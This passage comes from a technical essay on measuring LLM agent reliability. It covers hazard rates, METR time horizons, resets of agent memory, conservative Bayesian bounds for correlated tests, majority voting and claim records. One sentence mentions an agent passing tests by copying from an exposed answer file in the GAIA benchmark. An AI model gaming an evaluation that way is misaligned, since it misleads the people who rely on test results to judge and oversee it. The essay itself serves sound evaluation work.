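A model that predicts the next step well may still predict failure poorly. Adding a second step of history to the paper's failure-prediction features lowered their average AUROC by 0.021. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers also rebuilt Pro2Guard, since renamed ProbGuard, with each kind of step as a state. This version had an average AUROC of 0.64 on five data sets, even with the best of 20 settings chosen for each. The researchers' own features, which include error rates and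 message lengths, averaged 0.82. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and ProbGuard normally uses hand-written descriptions of unsafe states, but the result suggests that the kind of step alone is a weak predictor of failure.

Findings on reasoning are more favourable to the first-order assumption. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) divided models' reasoning into inferred states and found that a first-order chain fitted better than a second-order one in the large majority of runs by reasoning models. Applying the one-step probabilities twice also gave roughly the observed two-step probabilities. But these states describe reasoning, not tool calls, and the refund example shows that a two-step check can miss a lasting effect of memory.

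Other work suggests what to add to the state. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents from the files and programs that another agent left behind. This inherited work already passed an average of 91.6% of the tests on one benchmark and 47.6% on another. An agent's first step could be labeled "planning" in both cases, although the remaining work is very different. Adding the share of tests passed to the state would distinguish them. *Divergent Paths* (2026) groups recurring pairs of actions and results, and finds that successful and failing runs move further apart as their histories grow. This could mean that the earlier steps matter, or only that states near the end of a run reveal more about its outcome.

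No published study appears to have tested an absorbing chain's success forecasts on held-out runs of real agents, but the data for such a test now exist. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analyses 147,002 public runs by coding agents with known outcomes, including repeated attempts at the same task. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) provides a program for labelling the steps of such runs and a set of labelled examples. A researcher could fit a chain to the first 50 steps of each run and use it to predict how many runs succeed within 100 steps. The test should hold out whole tasks, because randomly splitting the runs would put attempts at the same task in both the training and test sets and make the forecast look more accurate than it would be on new tasks.

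## Failure rates that change during a run, and the effect of resets

In the chains in the last section, a tool call is as likely to fail on step 50 as on step 5. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues likewise keep the chances of moving between hidden states constant through a session. If the risk changes as the agent works, forecasts for longer runs will be wrong. The direction of the change also determines whether restarting the agent partway through makes it more reliable.

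### Hazard and its three shapes

The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If hᵢ is the hazard at step i, then

chance of n steps without a failure = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

A constant hazard suits failures with an outside cause that can occur at any time, such as a network timeout. The hazard rises when errors or old text build up. It falls when the hardest part of the work comes first, for example when a coding agent has to get an unfamiliar program running before it can change anything. It also falls when the weakest runs fail early, leaving the stronger ones.

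The invoice agent can produce a rising or a falling hazard, depending on the state of its notes when the session starts.

| Invoice | Hazard, starting with clean notes | Hazard, starting with the long-run mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Both columns describe the same agent. When sessions start with clean notes, the hazard rises because the notes have had more time to become contaminated. With the long-run mix, one session in six starts with contaminated notes. Those sessions tend to fail early, so the sessions that have not yet failed are mostly those with clean notes.

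Differences between tasks can have the same effect. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1% at every step and the other half have a hazard of 20%. The average hazard among tasks still running is 10.5% at the first step, 3.0% at the 11th and 1.3% at the 21st. The average falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though each task's hazard stays the same.

### Ord's half-life

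Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. His data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated how long skilled people take on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and recorded how often agents completed them. If t is the human time for a task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, a constant hazard gives

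success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

METR calls h the 50% time horizon, and in Ord's model it is also a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves have one parameter instead of two and fitted about as well as METR's own, but he did not formally test the fit.

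People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which should have fallen to 0.4% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.)

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model in which the hazard can change:

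success rate = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this finding in February 2026 and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

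But the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's own log-logistic curve, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets the slope. Each curve was the better fit for seven models. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
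| Length at which 80% succeed | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Length at which 99% succeed | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree on the success rate for four-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord puts the gap at a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to real agents and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", so a company that needs 99% reliability can't get a reliable figure for that horizon from either curve.

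### METR's measurements in 2026

In March 2026, METR tested several curves by how well they predicted results on groups of similar tasks left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but several others, including the Weibull curve, did similarly well. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's usual curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

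A few failures on very short tasks had a surprisingly large effect on Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon. METR altered the model's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the results but made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9.

The data are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR's analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its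 running list of results, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that needs judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), also a second-hand account, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long.

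A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, 20 invoices that take a clerk ten minutes each are a ten-minute task done 20 times. The horizon therefore leaves out any effect that handling one invoice has on the next.

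### Why the curve does not show the hazard within a run

METR's curve compares different tasks, so it doesn't directly show how an agent's failure rate changes during a single task. The curve may fall slowly only because some long tasks are easy for an agent. METR found that even among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

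Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how far it goes. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ, and λ varies across tasks with an exponential distribution whose average is 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with slope β = 1, where the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost exactly that ratio, so its curve could have come from tasks that each had a constant hazard.

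Ruiqi Zhao also considers tasks that differ in difficulty but share one Weibull shape k. A curve fitted across such tasks gives only a lower limit for k, so Hamilton's value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeating each task supplies some of the missing information. In this model, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long, which is twice as long for a constant hazard (k = 1) and 1.4 times as long for k = 2. If β is 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time when k is 0.8, 36% when k is 1 and 43% when k is 2.

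Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear case of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, three of five strong models showed a rise when the comparison used runs from different batches, but none of ten models did when it used only tasks with measured human times.

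The test assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length. Applying the result to a single run also requires assuming that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Otherwise the result might mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. The evidence suggests that the hazard does not fall during a run, but settling the question would require running the same task at several lengths.

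### Measuring the hazard in a session

An assessor with many sessions of separate tasks can observe the agent at every position and estimate the hazard directly:

hᵢ = sessions whose first failure is at task i / sessions that reached task i without a failure

The assessor should draw tasks so that the later ones are no harder than the earlier ones. A session that ends early for an unrelated reason counts in the denominator up to the point where it stopped.

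First failures are a poor way to detect an agent that gets worse, because sessions with bad notes drop out once they fail. If the invoice agent starts with clean notes, its hazard is 2.0% on the first invoice and 3.7% on the 20th. The assessor would need about 2,500 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the agent continues after its failures, its overall failure rate on the 20th invoice is 7.8%, and about 200 sessions are enough.

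To include such changes in a hidden Markov model, the assessor can let the chance of contamination depend on the position in the session or on the amount of text in the context. Suppose this chance rises steadily from 1% after the first invoice to 3% after the 20th. The chance of 20 successes is then 50%, close to the 49% given by a constant 2% chance of contamination. If the rise continues at the same rate, the chance of 40 successes is 17%, compared with 23% under the constant chance. A constant-chance model that fits 20-task sessions well can therefore overestimate the chance of success in longer ones.

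When the probabilities in a chain of steps change over time, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the records into segments. For instance, an assessor could fit one chain to the first 20 steps of each run and another to the rest.

### Software ageing and planned restarts

Ordinary programs can also become less reliable the longer they run. A server that never releases some of the memory it uses will slow down and eventually crash. Engineers call this software ageing. Restarting the program before it crashes is called software rejuvenation. *Software Rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) models these restarts with a Markov chain whose states are healthy, aged, crashed and restarting. A planned restart causes some downtime but can prevent a longer outage.

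Suppose a program runs for an average of ten days before it ages, crashes an average of three days later, and takes two hours to recover. It is down for about 56 hours a year. Restarting it as soon as it ages, at ten minutes per restart, would cut that to about six hours. Restarting would cause more downtime than waiting for crashes only if each restart took more than about an hour and a half.

Operators often can't see when a program has aged, so in 1995 Garg and colleagues, including Puliafito and Trivedi, modelled restarts at fixed intervals. An interval that is too short keeps interrupting a healthy program, while one that is too long lets the program crash before it is restarted.

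A restart improves the chance of finishing without a failure only if it lowers the hazard. For a Weibull hazard, dividing a run into m equal parts with a full reset between them changes the success rate from S to

S^(m^(1 − k))

Dividing a run with a 50% chance of success into four parts, with resets between them, raises the chance to 71% if k is 1.5, leaves it at 50% if k is 1, and lowers it to 30% if k is 0.6. A company that used Hamilton's k of 0.6 to describe the hazard within a run would therefore avoid resets, even though that hazard might be rising.

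### Resetting the invoice agent

If R(m) is the chance of m successes in a row from clean notes, restoring clean notes after every m invoices gives

20-task reliability = R(m)^(20/m)

This assumes the company has a correct copy of the notes to restore. If it deletes the notes instead, the agent also loses what it knows about suppliers. The last column of the table assumes the company deletes the notes at the start of the session and at each later reset. Without notes, the agent then succeeds on 96% of invoices, and it rebuilds the notes after one invoice.

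| Reset | Chance of 20 successes, restoring a correct copy | Chance of 20 successes, deleting the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Every 10 invoices | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Every 5 invoices | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Every 4 invoices | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Every 2 invoices | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Before every invoice | 0.67 | 0.44 |

If a reset restores the notes from a correct copy, more frequent resets are always better. If a reset deletes useful notes, resetting about every four invoices is best, but only slightly better than never resetting. Deleting the notes before every invoice is worse than leaving them alone unless the agent succeeds on at least 96.5% of invoices without them, which is 1.5 percentage points below its 98% success rate with clean notes.

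The company also has to check its copy of the notes. A copy saved at a random moment has a one in six chance of containing a wrong rule. Restoring an unchecked copy before every invoice leaves the expected failure rate at 8.3%, the same as with no resets. But if the copy is bad, the agent fails on 40% of invoices until someone notices.

When the company learns of failures immediately, it can restore a correct copy of the notes after each one. This lowers the average number of errors in a 20-invoice session from 1.2 to 0.7, about the same as restoring the notes every five invoices. Resetting after each failure requires fewer than one reset per session on average. The chance of a session without any failure stays at 49%, because the first reset comes after the first error.

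### Clearing or summarising an agent's context

The comparison with software ageing works best for leftover material that has no further use, such as old error messages, failed attempts, and the older turns in Sinha and colleagues' running-total exercise.

Unlike memory that a program has failed to release, an agent's notes can be valuable. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, for example, deleting the agent's memory would have lowered its average performance. Clearing the context also doesn't remove any wrong entries from the supplier list or the ledger.

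Many agents use compaction, in which a model replaces a long context with a summary. The summary may keep a wrong rule, leave out a useful one or introduce a new mistake. Suppose the invoice agent summarises its notes after every five invoices, and each summary removes a wrong rule half the time. If the summaries never introduce errors, the chance of 20 successes rises from 49% to 52%. If more than about 2.3% of the summaries of clean notes introduce a wrong rule, the agent does worse than with no summaries. The limit is so low because the notes are usually clean, so most summaries have no wrong rule to remove but could still add one.

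In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment, repeated rewriting spoiled lessons drawn from correct solutions, which suggests that this risk is real. Writing each summary from the original records may therefore be safer than writing it from the previous summary. *MIRAGE* found that the benefit of compaction also varies between models.

A filter can remove bad records while keeping useful ones. Xiong and colleagues' hospital-records agent did much better when it saved only results that matched the known answers. Companies rarely have such answers, so their filters would probably remove fewer errors and also discard some good records.

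To choose a policy for a particular agent, the assessor can randomly assign whole sessions to one of four treatments: leaving the notes alone, summarising them, restoring a checked copy or deleting them. All sessions should start from the same saved state. The assessor needs about 120 sessions per treatment to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 49% success rate from 67%, and about 1,250 to distinguish 49% from 55%.

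## Stating a claim when the dependence is uncertain

After a company decides how often to reset its agent, someone has to state how reliable the agent is, usually without knowing how strongly its tasks affect one another. This uncertainty matters most when the agent has a perfect record.

Suppose the invoice agent has run without resets and entered its last 60 invoices correctly. An assessor who treats invoices as independent would claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on less than 4.9% of invoices. The agent's true failure rate is 8.3%. If invoices were independent, an agent with that rate would enter 60 in a row correctly only 0.5% of the time. But the agent's notes link its invoices, which raises the chance to 9.4%, so about one in 11 stretches of 60 invoices would support the false claim.

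Every agent in the table fails on 8.3% of invoices in the long run.

| How outcomes depend on one another | Chance of 60 successes in a row | Successes in a row needed to rule out 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 35 |
| Each depends only on the last outcome | 1.8% | 45 |
| Notes change as in the invoice example | 9.4% | 77 |
| Notes change ten times more slowly | 22% | 128 |
| Every outcome is the same as the first | 91.7% | No number is enough |

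In the second row, the assessor allows for dependence but uses too simple a model, and still wrongly rules out the true rate after 60 successes. The assessor can't tell from a clean record alone which row applies.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis can include doubt about independence, but it normally needs a full prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one. Bishop and four colleagues proposed a way around this in 2011, called conservative Bayesian inference. It has four steps:

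1. Choose the limit b that the failure probability must not exceed.
2. State only the beliefs that the evidence before testing can justify, such as "we are 75% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000".
3. Consider every prior that agrees with those beliefs.
4. Update each prior with the test results, and report the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this to a safety system that must respond on demand. The assessor holds the 75% belief above and wants to show that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. If the tests are independent and none fails, the least favourable prior puts 75% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. The first rate is the highest that the 75% belief allows, and the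 second gives a system that misses the target the best chance of passing every test.

Salako and Zhao model dependence with Klotz's 1973 two-state chain, which has two unknowns: the overall failure probability and the probability that a failure is followed by another. The assessor also states φ, their degree of belief that outcomes cluster. The least favourable prior assigns probability φ to a system whose failure probability is just above the limit and whose outcomes are all the same, as in the last row of the table above.

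Let θ be the belief that the failure probability is at most ε. After n tests without a failure, the lowest confidence that the limit holds is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

The three terms in the denominator represent three explanations for the clean record: the system is good, it is bad but was lucky, or it is bad but its successes cluster. The formula holds when φ is no larger than 1 − θ. It leaves out negative dependence, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, because Salako and Zhao found that such dependence makes almost no difference when no test fails.

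The next table uses their 75% belief and adds an illustrative φ of 1%.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 1% belief in clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

In the last column, confidence peaks at about 55,000 tests and then falls, even though every test succeeds. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A bad system whose outcomes are all the same has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. As the number of successful tests grows, the bad system therefore becomes a more likely explanation relative to the first system.

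An agent may pass every test and still be unreliable in use. The test cases may all be easy, the checker may miss failures, or the agent may copy from an exposed answer file, as was possible in the GAIA benchmark.

### The nuclear example and the value of a few failures

The same rise and fall occurs when the assessor has a full prior for the failure probability. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used the target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands set for a hardwired backup system at the Sizewell B power station. The software system there had an easier target of 1 in 1,000. They compared three assessors who were 60%, 63% and 83% confident in the 1 in 10,000 target before testing. Each gave a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. Confidence at first stayed close to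 what independence would give, but eventually fell towards zero for all three. It stayed close for longest when the assessor began with the most confidence.

Confidence does not collapse if the system might contain no faults, because a perfect system would also pass any number of tests. In Salako and Zhao's nuclear example, the assessor is 70% sure that a simple protection system is free of faults. If the assessor also gave clustering a 1% probability, confidence would rise towards 98.6% and level off.

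An LLM agent can hardly qualify for this exception. Salako and Zhao make the same point about self-driving cars, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be free of faults. In their example, the assessor wants to show that a fleet has no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Here a few failures can eventually help the case, because a failure followed by a long run of successes shows that outcomes are not all the same, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each extra failure greatly increases the miles required, and consecutive failures increase them more than isolated ones.

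If an assessor believes in clustering at least as strongly as they believe that the system meets its design goal, a few isolated failures leave the lowest confidence at zero however long testing continues. Salako and Zhao advise such an assessor to find stronger evidence before testing.

### Whether the bounds are too pessimistic

These bounds can seem too severe to use because they depend on differences in doubt too small for anyone to judge. In Salako and Zhao's calculation for a system that passes 100,000 tests, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047 under independence. A 0.35% prior belief in clustering raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. In the 75% example above, no number of clean tests can give 99% confidence if φ exceeds about 0.35%.

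Salako and Zhao reply that the pessimistic explanations are consistent with everything the assessor has stated, so ruling them out requires further evidence. More clean tests cannot provide that evidence, but checking whether the tests are too easy, or whether the checker catches known errors, might. Salako and Zhao also point out that the method doesn't always give a pessimistic answer. After 10,000 tests in the example, the two columns differ by less than one percentage point, so assuming independence hardly matters.

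Evidence that limits how strongly failures cluster also helps. If the assessor can show that a failure leads to another at most half the time, the same calculation with 1% doubt gives 99.97% confidence after 100,000 clean tests, instead of 96.5%. To gather this evidence for an agent, the assessor could start some sessions with bad notes and measure how quickly the agent recovers.

But this relies on the two-state chain, which uses only the last outcome. The invoice agent's failures are followed by another failure only 29.5% of the time, yet the first table shows that the chain greatly understates the agent's chance of a long clean run. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model can't represent longer memory or dependence that changes over time, and recommend a more general model when either seems likely. A full reset at fixed intervals gives firmer protection, since no bad spell caused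 by the agent's state can continue past the next reset. For most agents, the conservative bound is more useful for checking how much a claim relies on assuming independence than for predicting the failure rate.

### When the mix of tasks is uncertain

The operational profile is also uncertain. Suppose 20 of 100 randomly chosen invoices from a company's log are in foreign currency. The 95% interval for the true share is about 13% to 29%. As the share rises across that range, the invoice agent's failure rate rises from 7.5% to 9.5%, and its chance of 20 successes in a row falls from 46% to 38%.

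Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this kind of uncertainty in an assessment of several agents working together. Their method builds on HIP-LLM and needs three inputs: test results for each agent, a usage log or stated profile, and the rule that combines the agents' answers. If m of M logged tasks are of one kind, the method gives that kind an expected share between

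m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight of the prior, measured in tasks. With s = 2, the share of foreign-currency invoices is between 19.6% and 21.6%. This range reflects only the choice of prior, so the assessor still has to add the much larger sampling uncertainty.

The case study tested a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard statements. Three models read saved images of the page, and a majority vote decided which statements to keep. If V is the chance that the voting program itself fails, and Φ the chance that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

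V + (1 − V)Φ

Adding more models can't bring this below V. The formula is also slightly pessimistic, because the vote still works when two models leave out different statements.

Tunctürk and colleagues ran each model ten times on nine chemicals. They chose a profile in which 20% of tasks involve a chemical with one hazard statement and 80% involve a chemical with more, rather than estimating the profile from a log. For each model, they tried 32 priors and reported the range of average failure probabilities.

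| | Failures in the tests | Failure probability, counting every run | Failure probability, counting each chemical once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Majority vote, predicted from the three | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |

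Ten runs on one chemical are far from ten independent tests, and the paper puts the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. If every run is counted, the vote looks better than the two weaker models and no better than the best one. When each chemical counts only once, the ranges for the vote and the best model largely overlap, so we can't tell from the data which is more reliable. The treatment of dependence matters much more here than the profile. Letting the share of single-statement chemicals vary from 5% to 35% widened the vote's range only from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

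The main results also assume that the models fail independently. To test this assumption, Tunctürk and colleagues let a shared cause account for some or all of the best model's failures, which raised the upper end of the vote's range from 6.2% to at most 7.2%. This check is weak because the best model hardly ever fails, so a shared cause defined this way can add few failures. It leaves out the more serious case in which the two weaker models fail together and outvote the best one. On chemicals with several statements, the two would both fail about 4% of the time if they failed independently, but about 10% if Gemini failed only when Qwen did. They never failed in the same run, but Gemini's failures all came from one chemical and Qwen's from three, so chance could easily explain the lack of overlap.

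The vote gave one wrong answer in 90 runs. In that run, a server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. The formula doesn't cover this fallback, so an assessor should test what the system does when an agent is missing.

The study's ten-task figures, 53% to 70% for the vote, come from raising a one-task success rate to the tenth power. That calculation suits a system that reads each page afresh. For agents that share notes, the assessor would need to replace it with a model of dependence or count how many whole sessions succeed.

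### Choosing among models

Such a model has to predict whole sessions not used to fit it, not only the end of a session given its beginning, as in the July 2026 hidden Markov study. The assessor can calculate the difference between two models' log scores on each held-out session and check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain.

The candidate models should include different explanations for the clustering. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, for example, list change-point models, in which performance stays constant between abrupt shifts. These would suit an agent whose provider updates the model without notice. A hidden Markov model suits an agent whose notes repeatedly go wrong and recover.

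The assessor should also simulate sessions with a known failure rate to check that a model's intervals are wide enough. For 2,000 dependent invoices like those in the example, an interval that assumes independence would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. The simulations should use several kinds of dependence, because a method usually does well on data generated by the model it assumes.

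Finally, the assessor should compare the models' predictions of the result the company wants to know. The independent, two-state and hidden-state models predict success rates of 18%, 26% and 42% for 20 invoices in a row. If 42 of 100 held-out sessions succeed, the 95% interval is 33% to 52%, which rules out the first two models. If 10 of 25 succeed, the interval is 23% to 59%, so the two-state model remains possible.

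Models can also give similar forecasts for sessions of the length tested but different forecasts for longer ones. In the last section, the models with a constant and a rising chance of contamination give almost the same forecast for 20 invoices, but 23% and 17% for 40. Without tests of 40-invoice sessions, the assessor should report a range of 17% to 23%, and add the sampling uncertainty, instead of picking one model or averaging the two. In such cases, Zhao recommends giving a conservative bound or stating that the evidence does not support the claim.

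### Changes that void a claim

A claim covers one version of the agent under stated conditions. Zhao distinguishes changes in the service, in how it is used and in how people judge it, because each affects a different part of the evidence.

| Change | Effect on the old evidence | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including an update by the provider | The results describe a different agent | Run new sessions |
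| Instructions (prompt) | The results describe a different agent | Run new sessions |
| Memory policy, such as how often the agent summarises its notes | Links between tasks may change even if success on single tasks does not | Run new sessions of full length |
| Tools or permissions | New failures and side effects become possible | Run new sessions that include the changed tools |
| Users or mix of tasks | Results for each kind of task may still hold, but their average does not | Reweight the results if only the mix changed, and run new sequences if the order changed or memory links the tasks |
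| Judge or scoring rules | The agent is the same, but its recorded failures may differ | Judge the stored records again |

Results from the old version can still inform beliefs about the next one. Salako and Zhao describe work by Littlewood and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference when there is evidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. The assessor must separately justify the belief that the new system is no worse, because a newer model may use old notes differently.

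Regular retesting makes a false pass more likely. An agent exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the company tests it every month and accepts any pass, the chance of at least one pass in a year is about 46%. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions. A simple rule is to divide the permitted 5% among the tests planned for the year.

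### A claim record for the invoice agent

The record below applies these rules to the invoice agent, with invented test results. The company will let the agent work unattended only if at least 90% of its 20-invoice sessions contain no error.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | One fixed version of the model, instructions, tools and memory policy, with no resets of the notes in normal use |
| Use | Supplier invoices at one company, with about 20% in foreign currency, drawn at random |
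| Trial | One session of 20 invoices, with a two-hour limit |
| Start state | Notes copied from normal use on random days, with every file and database restored before each session |
| Failure | Any wrong supplier, amount or account code, any harmful side effect, or an unfinished session |
| Judge | Two clerks compare each entry with the original invoice, and a third settles disagreements |
| Evidence | 300 sessions spread over four weeks, of which 126 succeed |
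| Session success rate | 42%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 48% |
| Failure rate per invoice | 500 failures in 6,000 invoices, or 8.3%, with a 95% interval of 7.0% to 9.6% after clustering by session |
| Dependence | Invoices within a session may affect one another, while sessions are assumed independent after the full restore |
| Uncertainty about use | If the foreign-currency share is between 13% and 29%, the estimated session success rate is between 38% and 46% |
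| Supported claim | At least 33% of sessions succeed, with 95% confidence for any foreign-currency share in that range |
| Not covered | Longer sessions, batches of foreign-currency invoices, and errors that all the clerks miss |
| Decision | A person must check every entry before payment |
| Review | After six months, or after any change listed in the previous table |

The 33% is the lowest estimate in the profile range, 38%, minus about five percentage points for sampling error. The result is clear, unlike in Zhao's billing example, because the whole interval for the session success rate is far below 90%. Running more sessions of the same kind would almost certainly not change the decision.
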